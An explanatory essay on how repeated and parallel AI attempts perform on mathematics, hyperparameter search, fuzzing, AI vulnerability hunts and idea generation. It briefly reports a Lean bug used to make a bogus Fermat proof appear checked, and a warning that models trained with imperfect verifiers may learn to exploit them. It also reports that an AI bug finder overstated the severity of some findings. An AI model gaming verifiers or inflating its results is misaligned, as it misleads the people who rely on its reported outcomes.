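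Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 didn't settle the problem in a meaningful sense, for instance because the wording allowed an easy reading that Erdős hadn't intended. For eight of the remaining 13 conjectures, the literature already contained a solution, which left five. Feng and colleagues reached that final count a week after publishing the study, when they reclassified one solution as an independent rediscovery. They report that the slowest step was searching the literature and working out what a question meant, and that formal verification can't help with this. They conclude that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were hard.

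### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, avoided some of these difficulties by using problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Those mathematicians knew what each question meant and had a proof of the answer. In the first round in February 2026, the organizers made the problems public and let anyone submit solutions. The organizers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

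In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten problems and recruited thirty expert referees. One system produced no solution to one problem, which left 39 solutions to grade. Two or three referees read each solution, mostly over two days at Harvard, without knowing which system had written it. A solution that contained an error could still pass with minor revisions if the referees decided they would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without further review. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

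The referees often found routine steps worked out in detail and the hardest steps glossed over. Some solutions called a key claim standard without justifying it, or cited papers for results they didn't contain. This makes checking slow, because a quick reading of the careful parts gives a false impression of the whole.

Thirty referees could give this level of care to 39 solutions. If each system had submitted a thousand solutions to every problem, the same referees working at the same pace would have needed about 2,000 days. Computing was much easier to expand than refereeing, and the organizers set no limit on tokens.

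Barkallah and colleagues used the referees' reports to test a cheaper AI check. Their method rewrites a proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. A language model then checks each block separately, assuming that any other blocks it relies on are correct. On 16 First Proof solutions containing 24 errors that experts had marked, checking by block gave a better balance between finding errors and raising false alarms than asking the model to judge the original proof. Accepting a proof only if it passes all of several runs catches more errors, but also rejects more correct proofs.

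### Whether formal proof removes the problem

If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, a computer can check every step, so no referee has to look for gaps. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to require positive numbers is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Lean would correctly accept a disproof of that version, but the disproof wouldn't answer Fermat's question about positive numbers.

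A proof checker also doesn't show whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several Erdős problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, formalized in Lean. One of these problems, number 397, turned out to have appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

Lean can contain bugs as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one that the security company reported in September 2026. In one unusual case, the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different result from its logical definition. Trail of Bits used this mismatch to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem as checked. The flaw lay outside the kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most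 urgent part in about three hours and resolved the rest in five days. Users who followed Lean's advice and listed the proof's assumptions would have seen that it relied on the compiled code.

A more serious case had occurred in July, when Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug in the kernel itself. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a researcher had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. Both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. Nanoda did so because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed in a newer version. The Lean developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

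A second checker is therefore a useful safeguard, provided it is up to date and independent of the first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean, another checker, probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs because its developers derived it from the same code. Running a second checker is cheap compared with hiring a referee. Most of the checkers that complete Lean Kernel Arena's tests do so in under an hour.

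An honest attempt at a proof is very unlikely to hit such a bug by chance. But Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its weaknesses, and developers can now run AI systems on the same problem thousands of times. The risk per attempt then depends on how the developers trained the system, so a low rate of false acceptances on ordinary proofs doesn't show that the risk is low.

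### How much cheaper exact checking is becoming

AI systems can increasingly translate written proofs into Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that LeanMarathon formalized seven theorems from two papers, covering four Erdős problems, in three runs that its developers describe as autonomous. None of the finished proofs contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Anthropic has announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

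These examples don't yet show that formalization takes little effort for research in general. Barkallah and colleagues point out that Lean's libraries lack many of the definitions that modern mathematics uses, and that formalizing research can take experts months or years even with a lot of AI help. Checking an attempt may take only a few minutes in a field that the libraries cover well, but in other fields someone may have to write a new library first.

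Writing a correct statement of a problem is difficult, but experts have to check it only once, however many proofs they receive. A statement that takes a week to get right adds a week of work to a single attempt, but only about ten minutes per attempt when there are a thousand. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, takes this approach with 68 open problems, which AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, had 700 questions to interpret and only a few candidate solutions to spread that work over.

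Exact checking also requires a statement to check. Abouzaid and colleagues confined First Proof to proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a new theory was worth building, and judging a thousand rival theories would take far more of their time than checking a thousand proofs in Lean.

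## Hyperparameter sweeps, bug hunting and idea generation

Hyperparameter sweeps, bug hunts and idea generation are the usual examples of search-like work. They differ in how rare good results are and in how long it takes to pick them out.

### Random sweeps

A hyperparameter is a setting that an engineer chooses before training a model, such as the learning rate or the number of units in each layer. In a traditional grid sweep, the engineer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains the model with every combination. Testing four values for each of seven hyperparameters takes 16,384 training runs.

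In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued for choosing the combinations at random instead. The coverage formula then applies, and the success rate is the share of settings that are good enough. With 59 trials, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of settings. For the best 1%, the same chance takes 299 trials. These counts don't depend on the number of hyperparameters.

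With 59 machines, the sweep takes as long as its slowest run. An engineer with one machine would reach a setting in the best 5% after 20 runs on average but wouldn't recognize it, because nobody knows in advance what score such a setting gets. The engineer therefore has to do all 59 runs too, so the sweep is close to 59 times faster on 59 machines if the runs are about equally long.

The formula only covers how a setting ranks among those the engineer allowed, and the best 5% of a bad range can still be poor. Bergstra and Bengio saw a mild version of this problem when they trained small networks on eight image datasets. With seven hyperparameters, eight random trials matched or beat grids that had averaged 100 trials. When the search also covered image preprocessing, which included many harmful options, it took 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, the wider search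 found better models than the narrow one.

Random trials did so well because only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered much on any one set of images. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. An engineer can't drop the unimportant hyperparameters from the grid in advance, because the ones that mattered differed between image sets.

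### Learning from earlier runs

Workers in a random sweep don't use each other's results, although it is often clear early on that a setting is hopeless. Successive halving compares settings after short runs and gives longer runs only to the best. Suppose an engineer has nine settings, each of which takes nine hours to train fully. The engineer trains all nine for one hour each, retrains the best three for three hours each, and then retrains the best of those for nine hours. This takes 27 machine-hours, compared with 81 for training every setting in full.

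Successive halving is three times as fast here on one machine but no faster on nine. With nine machines, fully training every setting takes nine hours, while the three rounds take 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 hours, or nine if each round resumes from where the last one stopped. The method still saves computation, which the engineer can use to try more settings.

It also makes workers wait, because nobody knows which three settings are best until all nine have finished. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, gives an example with two workers, where one is idle while the other finishes the last run of a round.

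Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) introduced ASHA, a version of successive halving in which workers don't wait for a round to finish, in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*. When a worker becomes free, ASHA looks for a setting in, for example, the best third of those finished so far in its round. If there is one, the worker trains it for longer. Otherwise, the worker starts on a new random setting. Some of these promotions turn out to be mistakes when better results come in. Li and colleagues expect roughly √n mistakes among n settings in the first round, which is 10 in 100 but only 100 in 10,000.

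On the easier of two image-recognition tasks, a single worker running ASHA needed nearly 400 minutes to find a good setting, and 25 workers needed about 40. The speed-up was only tenfold because a lone worker had to try only a few hundred settings, and 40 minutes was already about as long as training one model. On the harder task, 25 workers cut the time from about 700 minutes to under 25. This speed-up is slightly more than 25-fold, which is possible because both times are averages over a few repetitions. With 500 workers tuning a language model, ASHA found good settings in about the time needed to train one model.

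Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting, which is why Li and colleagues call methods of this kind "inherently sequential". Running 60 trials in six batches of ten parallel runs takes only as long as six training runs, instead of 60, but the ten settings in each batch are chosen without knowing each other's results. Some parallel versions use made-up results for unfinished runs, so they choose settings from less accurate information.

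Learning from earlier trials helps more on some problems than others. In Li and colleagues' tests with one worker, ASHA, which picks settings at random, compared well with BOHB, which combines Bayesian optimization with successive halving. With 25 workers on the easier task, ASHA found a good setting 1.5 times as fast, although BOHB's final setting was slightly better. But Bergstra's *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, an early type of neural network that can have dozens of hyperparameters. Sequential methods found significantly better settings on the hardest of those problems.

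A sweep takes at least as long as one full training run, so an engineer may want to shorten each run by dividing it among several processors, even though this uses them less efficiently. Li and colleagues considered an image model that takes 24 days to train on one processor, and estimated that it could use up to 16 processors with at least 75% efficiency. At 75% efficiency, 16 processors would train the model in two days. An engineer with 128 processors could then train eight models every two days, or 96 in 24 days. Training each model on one processor would produce 128 models in 24 days, but none would be ready before the last day.

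### Crashes as verifiers

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Crashes are easy to verify because a computer can detect them automatically and a developer can confirm them by rerunning the same input. The same is true of failing tests.

Both kinds of check miss faults that nobody thought to look for, such as a program that shows one user another's data without raising an error. They also show only that something went wrong, not whether the bug is a vulnerability, meaning one that an attacker could use to do harm. That depends on how people run the software and what an attacker can already reach.

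Bug hunting also has no single stopping point. An attacker may need only one vulnerability, which makes the problem fully search-like for them. The software's developers want to find them all, and the last ones can take a great deal of effort.

### The price of the next bug

Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what adding machines achieves, using data from almost 300 open-source programs that took over four years of processor time to collect. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, the number of machines has to grow exponentially with the number of additional bugs, so each one might take twice as many machines as the one before.

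This happens because success rates vary, which also slows the growth of coverage. Suppose a program has six bugs. A random input triggers the most common one with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the next with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and so on down to 1 in a billion. If each machine tries a million inputs a day, one machine finds an average of 2.7 bugs on the first day, ten machines find 3.7 and a hundred find 4.7. Each additional bug requires ten times as many machines, although a hundred machines find the common bugs a hundred times as fast as one.

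Böhme and Falk give the example of a company whose 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. It rents 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker running the same fuzzer for a month would need 250 million machines to find another five, and even then might find fewer. Whoever searches first therefore has the advantage, as long as both sides search in the same way.

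The evidence for the two patterns is unequal. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of running their fuzzers on hundreds of machines by taking recordings of single campaigns and dividing all the times by the number of machines. They assumed that coordination adds no overhead. Their calculation that 512 machines cut five hours and 55 minutes to less than one minute depends on that assumption. They also assumed that the machines instantly share every useful input they find, so the machines aren't making independent attempts.

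The timing of discoveries in the recordings shows that new bugs take more and more computing to find. If anything, the recordings understate the computing needed, since coordinating the machines would add to it. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines would have reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight. An exception was libxml2, a library for reading structured text files. Partway through its three-month fuzzing campaigns, new discoveries unexpectedly sped up before settling into a second steady phase.

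### AI bug hunts in 2026

An AI model can read a program's code and work out where a mistake is likely, so it may easily find bugs that random inputs almost never trigger. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla used it on Firefox. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that the model found 271 unknown vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser, some up to 20 years old.

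In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe running the model about a thousand times to look for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and found one especially serious vulnerability, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the serious one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so anyone repeating the search on another program should expect to pay for about a thousand runs.

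Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

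These figures may make the model look better than it is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Anthropic may have sent the most convincing ones for review first. The model also overstated the severity of 13 of 27 findings listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

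### More reports than people can handle

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The number of patches was low partly because many of the reports were recent.

Tuskira, a security company, compared the two rates over the first nine weeks. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), it counted about 25 reported vulnerabilities a day and about one and a half credited fixes. Five months later, the gap had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a security company that has been critical of the project, compares Anthropic's public figures on two dates:

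| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The model added nearly 12,000 findings in eight weeks, and the number of recorded fixes rose by 15. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it. VulnCheck counted 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the 217 that Anthropic listed as fixed.

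People also fell behind in checking the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, by 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. In May, the outside firms had reviewed 1,900. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take about two years, even if the model found nothing more.

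Anthropic then released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, received 45 reports. He had assessed 25 of them when VulnCheck wrote about the project. Nineteen of those weren't vulnerabilities, and the other six were of low severity. Curl is an unusually hard target because people have examined its code for decades, so other projects may get more useful reports.

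Stenberg writes in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that each report takes hours to days to assess, that better reports take longer, and that confirmed problems are usually quick to fix. The slow step for curl is therefore deciding whether a bug matters for security, which a crash or failing test can't settle.

Duplicates waste more of the maintainers' time. VulnCheck attributes the increase in duplicates to other people finding and fixing the same bugs while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* that many reported findings were duplicates of its own other findings. Separate runs of one model had found the same bugs, which often happens with independent attempts.

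Parallel bug hunts also overlap when different people run them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, calls the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools keep reporting the same bugs. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70.

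Mozilla did much better. It fixed all 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 and made 423 security fixes in April, up from the previous record of 76 in March. This was partly because Mozilla had the AI write and run a test case for each suspected bug, so fewer false reports reached a person. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla's developers on the untested reports they had seen only months earlier, when anyone could easily prompt a model to find a "problem" that took the developers a long time to answer.

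Mozilla also had enough people to fix the bugs. More than 100 contributed code to the fixes, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. Most bugs can be fixed separately, so a project with a hundred programmers can divide the work among them, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

Checking AI findings before reporting them can help maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Somebody still has to do the checking or build a verifier that can.

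### The best of many ideas

If the quality of research ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of ten random ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, but the gain can still be large. If each standard deviation doubles an idea's value, the best of ten is worth about three times as much as a typical idea, and the best of 1,000 about nine times as much.

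This assumes that somebody can tell which idea is best. If a judge's scores have a correlation r with the ideas' true quality, and both follow normal distributions, the quality of the highest-scoring idea is on average only r times as far above the mean as that of the best idea.

| Ideas | Perfect judge (r = 1) | Fairly good judge (r = 0.7) | Weak judge (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
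| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The weak judge does worse with 1,000 ideas than the perfect judge does with ten, and would need several million to match that result. A research group with a weak judge gains more from improving its judgement than from generating more ideas.

### Duplicate ideas

The table also assumes that the ideas differ from one another. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, generate 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. They used a program to score how similar the ideas were in meaning and discarded any that were too close to an earlier one. Only about 200 of each 4,000 remained. The exact number depends on the similarity cutoff, but new ideas clearly became rarer as the model generated more.

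If the 4,000 ideas had been independent draws, the best would have been about 3.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 200. Losing 95% of the ideas to duplication therefore reduces that gain by only a quarter. Duplicates do more harm to someone who pays for each idea or has to read them all.

Switching between models adds less variety than one might expect. In one test in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. A metaphor is far simpler than a research idea, though, and a more detailed prompt might produce more variety.

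### People who brainstorm apart

Psychologists have compared people thinking of ideas together with people doing so alone. In a typical experiment, four people discuss a practical question for about 15 minutes. Four others work on the same question alone, and the experimenters combine their lists, counting each repeated idea once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) reviewed 22 such comparisons in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, showed no clear difference.

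Diehl and Stroebe then found that the main cause of the loss was that only one person in a group can talk at a time. Fear of criticism and the expectation that others would do the work explained only a small part of it. In one experiment, they put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when another member of the group was speaking. Those who had to wait their turn produced about half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked, or even fewer.

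The loss therefore comes from taking turns, and a group that exchanges ideas in writing can avoid much of it. The experiments also used easy questions that anyone can think of an idea for within seconds. They provide little evidence about problems where one person's idea makes the next one possible.

Having more ideas also doesn't guarantee a better choice. In *Productivity Is Not Enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) asked groups to produce ideas and select the best ones. People who had worked apart again came up with more ideas, but the ones they selected were no better than those selected by people who had worked together. In both cases, the selected ideas were not significantly better than a random pick from the same list. When the choice is random, r is zero, and generating more ideas doesn't raise the expected quality of the one chosen.

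### Finding out which ideas work

AI judges had similar trouble with research ideas in 2024. Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested whether judges could tell highly rated ideas from poorly rated ones. The best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so the AI may not have had a reliable judgement to match. Newer models may judge better, but low agreement among experts would still make that hard to measure.

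Experts can agree about an idea and still be wrong about how it will turn out. In the 2024 study, reviewers had rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who carried them out and wrote short papers on the results. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on this. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared.

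Carrying out an idea tests it far better than reading it does, but at 100 hours each, testing a thousand ideas would take one person about 50 working years. The tests can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. Searching through thousands of ideas is practical when a computer can try each one in minutes and score it automatically. Otherwise, the number of ideas worth generating depends mainly on how many experiments people can run.

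## Which mathematical problems yield to many attempts

In many mathematical problems, a computer can test each candidate solution in minutes. The solution is an object, such as a counterexample, a set of numbers with a required property, or an arrangement that improves a known bound. Other problems, like Fermat's Last Theorem, require a proof that covers infinitely many cases. Mathematicians also look for new definitions, theories and questions, which are much harder to judge.

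A single problem can require both finding an object and proving a result. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) puts it between 593 and 868 in 11 dimensions. Finding an arrangement of 594 spheres would raise the lower limit, and a computer could check the arrangement by measuring distances. Lowering the upper limit requires a proof about every possible arrangement.

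A search for an object may also never end, because the object may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another Epoch AI collection, which has 50 open problems whose solutions a program can check. Its makers estimate that 10–40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. Most open problems don't fit this format, because they ask for a general proof.

In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a public conversation in March, the mathematician Terence Tao said he expected AI to make a lot of progress on finding objects with given properties. He was less hopeful about theories and definitions. He said an AI system might propose a hundred conjectures or strategies, but only a human expert could give an informed opinion on them.

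*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that used AI in mathematics, counts 510 open problems that the papers fully resolved. The conjecture was true in 329 cases and false in 181. If the type of solution were all that mattered, AI systems would mostly produce examples and counterexamples, so the larger number of true conjectures is weak evidence against sorting problems by type of solution. It is weak because a single example can prove some conjectures, a disproof can require a long argument, and mathematicians tend to conjecture things they have reason to believe.

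### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Google DeepMind built FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, to find mathematical objects by writing programs. Georgiev and colleagues, a team of four that includes Tao, illustrate the method with a puzzle about 50 points. The aim is to join as many pairs of points as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search would add or remove one line at a time. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change a program that draws the lines:

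1. A mathematician supplies a scoring program and a simple first program that draws some lines.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The scoring program runs each version and counts its lines, with a penalty for triangles and loops of four.
4. The versions with the highest scores become starting points for the next round.

The best objects are often regular enough for a short program to describe, so searching among programs avoids many irregular, mediocre candidates. When scoring is very fast, AlphaEvolve usually develops programs that search for good objects themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick trials.

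Computers can write and score many candidate programs at the same time, but the rounds must run one after another because later rounds build on the best programs from earlier ones. AlphaEvolve took five to ten rounds, over an hour or two, to beat a published construction for overlapping thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible.

Georgiev and colleagues ran one problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. The threads shared their best results, so they weren't independent attempts. With 20 threads, the search beat the previous record much sooner than with two, but made more calls to the language model in total. Since 20 threads make calls about ten times as fast as two, the speed-up must have been less than tenfold.

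Some of the human work is serial too. Setting up a problem took the team a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months refining their goals and scores. They often noticed a missing requirement only after seeing what the search produced.

### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result on most, beat it on several and fell short on others. The table gives five examples:

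| Goal | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | side 2.912 | side 2.895 |
| Most efficient difference base (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, with example code |
| Most triples of points with no tetrahedron, as a share of all triples | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Longest sequence with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |

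A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Its score is the square of the set's size, divided by n. AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the team gave it code for a known type of construction.

In the tetrahedron problem, the search usually reached 5/9 in a single round and then found nothing better. Mathematicians conjecture that 5/9 is the best possible value. If they are right, more attempts can't improve on it, but no number of failed attempts would prove the conjecture.

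In the discrepancy problem, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve's sequences reached 200 terms before progress slowed. After the team suggested a multiplicative pattern, in which, for example, the term in position 15 is the product of those in positions 3 and 5, its sequences reached 380 terms in the same time.

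Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to an object raise its score, so the search can progress steadily. AlphaEvolve was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had spent the time to look for. They don't think it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

Some searches were limited more by missing information than by too few attempts. In a problem about small sets of points in a finite plane, AlphaEvolve found better sets as soon as the team told it what size was possible, even without explaining how to reach that size. Repeating the search with the original prompt might have kept producing worse sets.

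Better language models can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. FunSearch used small models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models and puts more information in its prompts, needs thousands. On one easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to beat the record, at a total cost of a few dollars. But on the finite-plane problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

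AlphaEvolve can also search for a rule that works for every size, but confirming the rule requires a proof. It found such a rule for sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Google's Deep Think wrote a proof for three dimensions, and AlphaProof, another Google system, translated it into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were harder, and mathematicians had to check them by hand.

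### One attempt at each of many problems

Spreading attempts across many problems can produce more theorems than repeating them on one, but it gives a lower chance of solving any particular problem. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems in one attempt. One attempt at each will solve about ten, but someone who needs the answer to one particular problem has only a 1% chance of getting it. A thousand attempts at that problem will almost certainly solve it, but none of the others.

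In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team tried its agent on 353 open Erdős problems. The agent resolved 9 of them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. At $300 per problem, the total would be about $106,000, or about $12,000 per success.

Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the 353 were formal statements in Lean, including variants and parts of the same problem. The nine successes covered seven problems. Four of those were clearly resolved, and whether a fifth was resolved depends on how one reads "density". The other two remain open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

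Tao described the same pattern in March. He said AI hadn't really helped with the Erdős problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but had solved perhaps 20 or 30 from the "very long tail" of problems with almost no follow-up research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* likewise calls the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January low-hanging fruit.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on Bloom's site roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. An open problem there isn't necessarily hard. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly by finding existing work. For the same reason, *From Solvers to Research* warns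 against treating the 13 meaningful results from Google DeepMind's 700 conjectures as a success rate for proofs.

Two young amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Price asked for a solution, had a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeated this until a solution seemed correct. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair's first apparent success repeated a result that Erdős had published in 1977. By 4 January they had solved another problem, number 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. They also noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that the answer was unknown, so a discouraging prompt can hold back every attempt that uses it. They therefore wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier.

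Theorems that already have proofs give a cleaner measure of what repeated attempts achieve. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, with the papers' proofs hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 23.6% of them in at least one of five runs, with up to ten rounds of criticism and revision in each run. A GPT-5.5 system that planned its own intermediate results reached 25.4%. Repeated runs and revision both raised the share of theorems proved, but each system left about three quarters unproved. AI judges graded the proofs, so these figures may include some mistakes, although one of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct.

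### Sixty-eight hard conjectures

Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site for FrontierMath Erdős, which he and Adamczewski published in September 2026. He judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, made 272 attempts between them and resolved none.

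Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various settings. Over all attempts, it resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Time for each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
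| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, two to five on each, and resolved none of them. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the fixed-budget run. The cost per resolved conjecture was about $10,000 in the fixed-budget run and $44,000 overall, although some of the extra money was spent solving the same conjectures again.

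The successes were heavily concentrated, so success rates clearly varied a lot between problems, as with the computer-game bugs. Adamczewski and Bloom counted 192 attempts on these 61 conjectures, and Astra succeeded in 14 of them, or about 7%. If every conjecture had had a 7% chance per attempt, Astra would have solved about 12 conjectures at least once, and six successes out of six on any one would have been almost impossible.

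Running attempts in parallel could only save time on #74, because Astra disproved it every time. The six attempts took just under 11 hours on average, and the fastest took five. Six workers starting together would have been about twice as fast as one, but would have used nearly three times as much machine time. The four attempts at #126 averaged 12.5 hours and the fastest took eight, so four workers would have been about 1.6 times as fast as one.

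Repeated attempts also produced different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of #74 and three among the four proofs of #126. Problem 126 is to find how many different primes must divide at least one of the sums obtained by adding every pair from n whole numbers. Astra's three arguments show that the number of primes grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), respectively. Further attempts therefore gave a stronger theorem after the original question was settled.

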